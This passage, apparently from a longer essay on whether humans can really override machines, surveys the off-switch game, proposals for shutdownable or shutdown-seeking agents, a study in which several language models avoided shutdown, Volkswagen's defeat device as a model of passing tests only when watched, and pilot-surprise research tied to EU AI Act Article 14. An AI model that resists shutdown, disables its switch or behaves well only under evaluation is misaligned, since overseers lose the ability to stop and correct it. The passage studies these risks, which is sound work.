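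Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human. It is considering an action, but it does not know what the action is worth to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents this uncertainty as a choice by Nature, which fixes a value that the human knows and the robot doesn't. The game then has two steps:

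1. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait.
2. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is again worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot gives +10 a probability of 0.6. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if she never makes a mistake, because she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot therefore waits. It needs no special rule about obedience, since her decision shows whether the action is good, which the robot doesn't know.

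With a perfect human, waiting is never worse than acting, but the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good. At a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the human still catches every bad action but wrongly stops 5% of the good ones, the value of waiting falls to about 9.4, so by its own estimate the robot does better to bypass her. At a probability of 0.6, the same mistakes would hardly matter, and waiting would still be worth 5.7.

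More generally, if she wrongly stops a fraction *e* of good actions and catches every bad one, the robot waits only if its confidence is below 1 / (1 + *e*).

| Good actions she wrongly stops | Confidence above which the robot bypasses her |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never bypasses her |
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 66.7% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a result for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In words, it comes to this:

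> incentive to wait = σ² × (how strongly her approval responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is the benefit of correction by someone whose decisions depend on the action's value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the switch operated at random. A confident robot has a small σ², so the benefit is small and even a few mistaken stops can outweigh it.

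A robot should sometimes bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch. The case for locking out an aircraft's ground spoilers in flight is similar, because both designs protect people from a mistaken command.

The toddler's car is right to be confident, but a robot can be confident and wrong. Suppose it gives each of 100 actions a 0.99 probability of being good, but only 60 are. It expects a total of 980 from acting and about 940 from waiting for the human, so it acts without giving her a chance to intervene, and gets 200. If it had waited, it would have got 570, because she would have stopped all 40 bad actions and wrongly stopped only 5% of the good ones.

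A mistaken robot that was unsure of itself would have waited. The human needs the switch whenever the robot is mistaken, but she loses it if the robot is also confident. As at Warsaw, the same condition can help create the need for a control and also remove the control. The robot moves first in this game, so the switch is gone before she can press it. In this respect the switch is more like the packing robot's speed lockout than Martin's wire, which goes dead only when something touches it.

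Making the robot less confident is only a partial remedy. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is less than fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But slight uncertainty is not enough, because a robot that is 99% sure its action is good will still bypass a human who wrongly stops 5% of good actions. Adding doubt that the evidence does not justify also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

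The incentive can also fail in other ways. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that did might not be guaranteed to learn what we prefer. In the original game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

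### The shutdown problem

The robot in the game at least has the human's good as its goal. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to design a "corrigible" agent, one that people could correct even if they had given it the wrong goal. Thorstad (2026) lists their requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

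The philosopher Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, works with a narrower version, which asks for an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The first requirement has the same form as the simple conditional analysis, and by itself it has a similar weakness. An agent that kept everyone away from the button could meet this requirement, because it would still shut down if anyone pressed the button. Its operator would be like Betty, the coma patient who would raise her arm if she tried but cannot try. The second requirement rules out such an agent.

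*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) uses a small model that shows why both requirements are necessary. A learning agent called the child earns reward for serving the requests of a supervisor called the mother. The child can also switch her off, which stops her from interrupting its other rewards. In the training setting, once the reward for care falls below about 82% of the child's own reward, the child switches her off rather than defying her requests, so a record of how it answered them would look good until she was switched off.

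An agent may interfere with its off switch even if it has no fear of death. The usual reason is that most goals are easier to achieve while the agent is still running. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Soares and colleagues explored adjusting the agent's goals so that it is indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, objects to some later proposals of this kind because they produce agents that behave as if nobody will ever shut them down. Such an agent would have no incentive to keep its off switch working, so it could let the switch fail and leave the operator without an override.

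Indifference is also hard to maintain. By a "preference" Thornley means only that the agent would reliably choose one thing over another. Suppose an agent makes money for its user and prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1. In a third, shorter run, a person presses the button early. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short run, and may have a reason to delay the shutdown. If it is instead indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run, and may have a reason to bring the shutdown forward. With more possible levels of earnings, the agent could still be indifferent between the short run and a long run at only one of those levels.

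### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

That argument assumes that when an agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one of them will make the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes to build agents for which this is false. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Thornley's agent would likewise have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however much one of them was improved.

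It would be alarming if the agent therefore tossed a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never simply chooses how long it will run, because each option leaves some chance of every length. Given some further assumptions, an agent with these preferences will not pay anything to change those chances. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

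| Option | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores the percentages and compares the options within each column. Resisting takes effort that could have made another paperclip, so allowing shutdown is better in both columns, and the agent allows it.

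The proposal's main attraction is that an operator can still switch off an agent that has a worthless goal and no doubts about it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot that was confident and wrong removed the human's control.

The argument only works if the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, but discusses exceptions. In one, the agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. The agent has not tried to stop anyone from pressing the button, but no one can reach it. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. An agent might also build other agents that do resist shutdown. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, since that is easy, and the copies would be neutral too.

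The same neutrality can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works but only a 1% chance if it steals, so on average the user would end up with $100 from work and $3 from theft. The agent steals anyway, because theft pays a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley points out that people can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid crime, but by then it has already stolen the money. Knight Capital's staff likewise disconnected their router only after the firm had lost money.

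Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train such preferences by reducing an agent's reward when it repeatedly chose runs of the same length. Their simpler agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button that delayed shutdown. On 200 grids not used in training, agents trained with two different algorithms scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 would mean choosing evenly between two lengths. They also collected about three-quarters of the coins available in the time they had chosen, which was 11% and 18% better than conventionally trained agents did. A language model that chose between written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and the maximum of 1 for usefulness. These results suggest that the training can carry over to new cases, though choosing from a list of five options about coins is a much simpler task for a language model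 than running a business.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. An agent that chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to extend its run can therefore get a perfect score, however many extra coins it misses when it doesn't. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximised that total would reliably choose the longer run.

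Thornley has a partial answer. Outside the grid, where every length always has some chance, the agent would not choose at random. It would pursue its goals as if it could not affect when shutdown came, so it could still make ordinary investments, such as giving up $1 now for $3 later. But it would not give up even a little to stay in service. The theft example shows how much could be lost as a result, so Thorstad seems right that the safety has a drawback, even if it is not quite the one that the grids suggest.

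### Agents whose goal is to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of shutting down. Its designers would put obstacles in the way and remove them once the AI had done some useful work. They would also choose obstacles that the AI could get past if it developed a dangerous ability. For example, they might keep a robot in a locked room and put a shutdown button just outside the door. If the robot learned to escape, it would press the button, and its owners would discover the new ability without being harmed by it.

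Shutting down is also easier to define than human flourishing, and an AI that has shut down cannot carry the goal to extremes. By contrast, an AI with the goal of making at least 1,000 paperclips might make a million to be sure it had not miscounted.

This AI would have no obvious reason to disable its off switch, because it wants to be switched off. But Soares and colleagues worried that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by behaving so badly that they had to. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure would at least be safe, because the AI would be off and its designers could try again. They also suggest reducing its computing power gradually, so that bad behaviour would lead to shutdown more slowly than useful work would. This seems a good answer if the AI draws disturbing pictures to get attention, but it is less reassuring if the quickest way to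 alarm people is to hurt someone.

Goldstein and Robinson describe another way the plan could fail. If designers try to make an AI want to shut down by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button, it may learn to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. It would then have an incentive to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it, which would leave the operator with a button that no longer works.

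They also concede that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. At best, then, this proposal lets people stop a system but not correct it. Flight 302's crew were in the same position after they used the cutout switches.

### How hard the problem is

Thorstad doubts anyone has shown that the shutdown problem is as hard as these proposals assume, at least where the stakes are human extinction. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, as the off-switch game assumes, and a system that cares at all about people's wishes has another reason to comply. Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop.

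Thornley argues for a further safeguard because we may fail to train agents to reliably respect requests to shut down. What counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. It may be hard to teach an agent the difference between avoiding shutdown by pleasing its user, which is part of its job, and avoiding it by manipulating her. Neutrality about the length of a run is simpler. This seems a good reason to want a second safeguard, even for someone who shares Thorstad's optimism about the first.

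The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad recounts a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0% in one of the three and 2% in another, but only to 72% in the third. That model's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that compliance took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad adds that most of the results for the other 12 models might count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. A separate team eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

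Thorstad reasonably thinks that one study of a harmless task provides little evidence about catastrophes. The results are more worrying for an operator who wants to know whether she can stop a system. A 2% failure rate would mean that one shutdown in 50 did not work, a risk most people would not accept when standing next to a robot. The rate also depended heavily on the instructions written beforehand, so two operators could give the same command to the same model and get different results because of a sentence neither of them had written.

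## Capacities that appear only under test: defeat devices, announced drills and the EU AI Act

An AI model might shut down on command during an evaluation but resist shutdown everywhere else. Its operators would then have no reliable way to stop it, despite its excellent test record. Martin's electro-fink, on its ordinary cycle, similarly makes a dead wire live whenever someone tests it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis calls this a finkish lack, meaning that the wire lacks a disposition it would gain if someone tested it.

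A mimic also passes tests, but it never gains the disposition. Johnston's gold chalice, which only a watching angel would shatter, is an example.

The packing robot could have a finkish lack. Suppose inspectors turn a maintenance key in the console before they test the stop button, and the key happens to bypass the relay that normally cuts the button's circuit. The robot stops at every monthly test, but the supervisor's button stops working again when the inspectors remove the key. The technician who cut the power at the mains whenever he saw someone press the button made the robot a mimic instead. A worker beside the arm is equally unsafe in both cases, but an inspector would expose the mimic by finding out what actually stopped the arm, and the finkish lack by finding out what changed when the test began.

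Lewis describes a subtler case in which a glass is fragile because of one property, but striking it would replace that property with another. The glass still breaks, but not because of the property it had before the blow. A test mode can also replace one mechanism with another. If the maintenance key switched the button from a slow circuit to a fast one, the robot would stop with or without the key, but the inspector would record a shorter stopping time than the supervisor could achieve without it.

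### Cars that ran cleanly in the laboratory

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting a "defeat device" to about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008. A defeat device makes a car's emission controls less effective in ordinary driving than in the official test. In that test, technicians drive the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds.

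According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, it ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration", and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on how people drove them. The limit was 0.07 grams a mile, so over 12,000 miles a car at the limit would emit 0.84 kg, and a car at 40 times the limit about 34 kg.

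These cars come close to having a finkish lack. They had no disposition to stay within the limit on the road, and they gained one when the test began. They weren't mimics, because their own emission controls cleaned the exhaust. Tampering with the measuring instruments would have been mimicry. The cars don't fit Lewis's definition exactly, because in his example the stimulus itself brings the disposition, whereas driving alone did not make these cars clean. One could also say that they were able to run cleanly all along and that the road calibration masked this ability. If we follow Kittle and include the circumstances, the cars were disposed to run cleanly on rollers but not on roads. A certificate saying so would have been accurate, but it would not have reassured people exposed to the exhaust.

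Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens greatly exceeded the emissions limit. More laboratory tests of the usual kind would not have exposed the defeat device. Volkswagen admitted to it only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could expect in normal use.

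Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that AI developers face a similar difficulty, because the behaviour they score in training cannot show how a model behaves when nobody is scoring it.

### What an announced drill supplies

An announced drill may affect an operator much as the laboratory test affected the cars, though without any intent to deceive. She knows from the announcement that something is about to go wrong, so she puts her other work aside and watches. If the drill always uses the same fault, she also knows what to look for and what the examiner wants her to do. During the drill she has the specific ability to override the machine, but that ability depends partly on the announcement, which she would not get in a real emergency.

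Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested eighteen working 747 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and published the results in 2013. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all eighteen responded correctly to each emergency when it came in the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

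*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* identifies the three events as a stall, windshear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and reports that the pilots took longer to respond when an event surprised them. Airline pilots practise these emergencies repeatedly, so a simple lack of instruction is unlikely to explain the errors.

The experiment does not fully explain what went wrong, because the unfamiliar emergency was unexpected and also looked different from the drill. Geven emphasised the difference in appearance, arguing that routine drills never let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms. A pilot who fails to recognise a stall needs different training from one who recognises it and freezes.

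### The same stall, with and without a warning

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, also point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's team gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a simulator, once with a warning and once without. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

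The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would happen as they crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected stall, they led the pilots to believe that the stall exercises were over and that a new session on sensory illusions had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which drew his eyes away from the instruments. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.4 when they had a warning.

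| Measure | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the load on the wings under control | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |
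| Recovered from the stall | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Each pilot had four steps to get right, making 80 in all. The pilots got 46 right with a warning and 20 without. Yet every pilot recovered both times, without coming close to a critical safety limit. Surprise therefore made the pilots much worse at following the procedure but had little effect on the outcome. Anyone who tests an override has to decide beforehand whether to judge success by the procedure or the outcome. For a supervisor with a colleague in the path of the arm, the outcome is surely what matters. But 20 recoveries out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, so the result does not show that surprise is harmless.

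Some of the two-second delay probably came from distraction, since the pilots were looking elsewhere when the stall began. That may make the test more realistic, because pilots can also be distracted when a real emergency begins. But the test may have been too gentle. The pilots reported about as much anxiety with a warning as without one, and people in a simulator know their lives are not at risk. Landman and colleagues also could not rule out that fuller training would protect pilots against surprise, because many pilots in the study missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming.

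Other research suggests that fright makes matters worse. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who startled more strongly processed information more slowly, although this pattern disappeared when the researchers compared whole scenarios, perhaps because workload mattered more. The Flight Safety Foundation reports an estimate that a severe startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. That might not matter in a slow chemical process, but a robot arm can injure someone in far less time. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots may abandon procedures they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind.

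Unpredictable drills can give people an ability that announced drills only appear to give. Ten pilots in the Netherlands practised engine and rudder failures in an unpredictable order, while ten others practised the same failures with full warning. All twenty then faced a new combination of failures without warning. Nine of the ten who had trained with unpredictable failures landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had trained with warnings. The practice was brief and the test followed soon afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

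### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act makes the difference between passing a drill and handling an emergency a legal matter. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include, for example, those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

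1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

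A provider could argue that "enabled" refers to a general ability, because providers sell a system months before anyone needs to override it and cannot know whether the operator will be awake then. On this reading, a working button, a clear manual and a person capable of learning to use them would be enough. A tennis player has this kind of ability to serve even when she is miles from a court with no racquet and therefore cannot serve.

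But the words "in any particular situation" fit a specific ability better. If the button is not working at the moment, or the operator cannot pick out the alarm that matters among thirty others, the operator cannot override the system in that particular situation. The article's purpose also supports this reading. Human oversight is supposed to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a skill cannot help with that if the operator is unable to use it when a risk arises.

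Article 14 is probably best read as requiring that overseers have the specific ability to intervene in the situations the provider can reasonably foresee. It can't require success every time, since no provider could promise that, and "appropriate and proportionate" allows less demanding measures where less is at stake. The article sets no rate at which an override has to work.

The fourth and fifth items also require different abilities, deciding in the fourth and intervening in the fifth. Someone who decides to override but finds that the stop button doesn't work has only the ability in the fourth. Betty, the coma patient whose arm would go up if she tried, would fail the fourth even with a working stop button beside her. Together, the two items cover both the attempt and its success, which the simple conditional analysis does not.

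Overseers can be aware of automation bias and still have it, so awareness is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A better test is to give them some wrong outputs. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of both beginners and experienced radiologists.

### Who has to show that it works

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarises how the Act divides oversight duties between a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider chooses the oversight measures and either builds them into the system or leaves them to the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

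This division makes sense, but override capacity depends on both the operator and the machine. The provider can show that the button works when an engineer presses it, and the deployer can show that its staff passed a course. Both records may be complete even if nobody has ever watched one of those staff members handle a fault in that system during a busy shift.

Article 9 partly closes the gap. It requires providers to test whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including the one on oversight, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. A provider could therefore commit to a figure, such as success in 95% of simulated emergencies with typical operators. But because the provider chooses the threshold and largely designs the test, it could make the system look better than it is, as a factory could by counting announced drills.

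Technical standards should eventually give more guidance. Sterz and colleagues explain that providers who follow them will be presumed to comply, but courts can still examine whether the oversight is effective. They worry that Article 14 is too vague for standard-setters to determine what effectiveness means. The lawyers in Langer's group add that no legal criterion can settle how much oversight is sufficient without a value judgement.

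The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, a provider will need stronger evidence than proof that a stop button exists.

### Four conditions and twelve assumptions

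Sterz and colleagues offer their four conditions to organise that evidence: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge, includes knowing which action would reduce the risk. Fitting intentions include giving due weight to other people's interests. They think Article 14 covers the first three conditions reasonably well but contains little about intentions.

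The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be false, with a real case for each. Several of these assumptions correspond closely to the four conditions.

| Condition | Mistaken assumption | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
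| Causal power | Operators have suitable means to override | Polish job centres, 2014–2019: advisers could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but had too much work, and some managers forbade it |
| Epistemic access | Operators know what to do | Basque courts and police: many users of a tool that predicts domestic violence had too little training to interpret its scores |
| Self-control | Operators are able to do the task | Tempe: the safety driver was watching a television show |
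| Fitting intentions | Operators want what their role requires | Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, 2016–2019: targets rewarded staff for issuing debt notices, not for checking them |

EDPS builds on the work of Sterz and colleagues, so the agreement between the lists isn't independent confirmation. But EDPS also questions assumptions that concern the system and the organisation more than the operator. One is that an automated system will hand over control when it meets a situation it can't deal with, though many systems have no means of recognising such a situation. Another is that oversight can make up for a poor system, which may tempt a company to skip testing on the expectation that a person will catch the errors. Even an overseer who meets all four conditions could be the wrong remedy for a system that should not be in use.

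Sterz and colleagues also claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible for reducing the risk and has fitting intentions. This seems too simple. In the last second before the impact, the Tempe driver could no longer prevent the collision, so by their definition she was not responsible for preventing it. The claim can hold if we apply it to an earlier time, when she could have put her phone away, but her responsibility at that time doesn't show that the override was effective when it was needed.

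An assessor can find out how often all four conditions hold at once only by testing the operator and the machine together. If each condition holds in 90% of emergencies, all four could hold together in anywhere from 60% to 90% of emergencies, depending on how often they fail on the same occasions. If the failures were independent, the figure would be about 66%.

### Tests that an operator could fail

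Four features of an emergency seem most worth varying: surprise, workload, time pressure and the fault itself. For the packing robot, a test programme might look like this:

| Feature | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | The inspector announces the drill | The fault appears without warning, late in a dull shift |
| Workload | The supervisor watches one robot | She watches eight machines with their usual alarms |
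| Time pressure | She presses the button when she is ready | The arm will hit a dummy in four seconds |
| Fault | The arm is moving slowly | The arm is moving fast enough to trigger the speed lockout |

Most inspections test overrides only under easy conditions. It is especially important to test them during the fault that calls for intervention, because the emergency may disable the control, as it did at Warsaw. A tester who can't reproduce the fault's physical conditions can at least feed the corresponding signals into the machine's logic.

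These tests can also show why an override fails. If the supervisor fails when every condition is hard, the tester can make one condition easy at a time. If she succeeds when someone takes over the other seven machines, her workload was masking her ability. If she succeeds only when the inspector warns her, the warnings in earlier drills gave her part of the ability those drills seemed to measure. If the arm keeps moving whatever she does, the fault is in the machine.

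Langer and colleagues suggest measuring how long an intervention takes as well as whether it works, and comparing a system's performance with and without oversight. Agreement rates are much less informative. EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This may be a sign of blind trust, or the system may be right 95% of the time, in which case perfect overseers would agree with it just as often. To tell the difference, an auditor needs to know what the police did when the system was wrong.

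Airport security offers a way to get such data without waiting for disasters. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether she caught them. Unlike an announced drill, which raises alertness for only an hour, these tests never stop. Any bag could contain a fictional weapon, so screeners are also more alert when a bag contains a real one, and the extra alertness doesn't inflate the results.

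The method works only if screeners can't tell the fictional threats from real ones. If the inserted images had unusually sharp edges, screeners might learn to look for those, much as Volkswagen's software checked for a motionless steering wheel.

### What testing costs

To be 95% confident that an override works at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 successes in a row. Even two versions of each of the four features give 16 combinations, which would take 944 trials to test to this standard. Half of these trials must surprise the operator, and an operator who has just had one unexpected fault will expect another. Each surprise trial therefore needs a new supervisor, and a factory with six could not find 472. It would do better to start with the hardest combination and accept a less precise answer.

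Realistic tests can also hurt people. An engineer can send a fast-moving arm towards a dummy, but nobody would deliberately land an airliner on one wheel in a tailwind to test its spoilers. Simulators avoid the danger, but the people in them don't feel all the fear they would in a real emergency. Unannounced drills in a working plant are also risky because an operator who believes the fault is real might shut down a process that is dangerous to stop suddenly. If most alarms are drills, operators may also respond more slowly to a real one.

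Real emergencies are too rare to provide much data. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, or about one in seven million. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect that as automation improves, the remaining surprises will become rarer and less alike. Neither training nor testing can cover them all. A supervisor who stopped a runaway arm 59 times in a row might still be unable to handle a fire behind the console.
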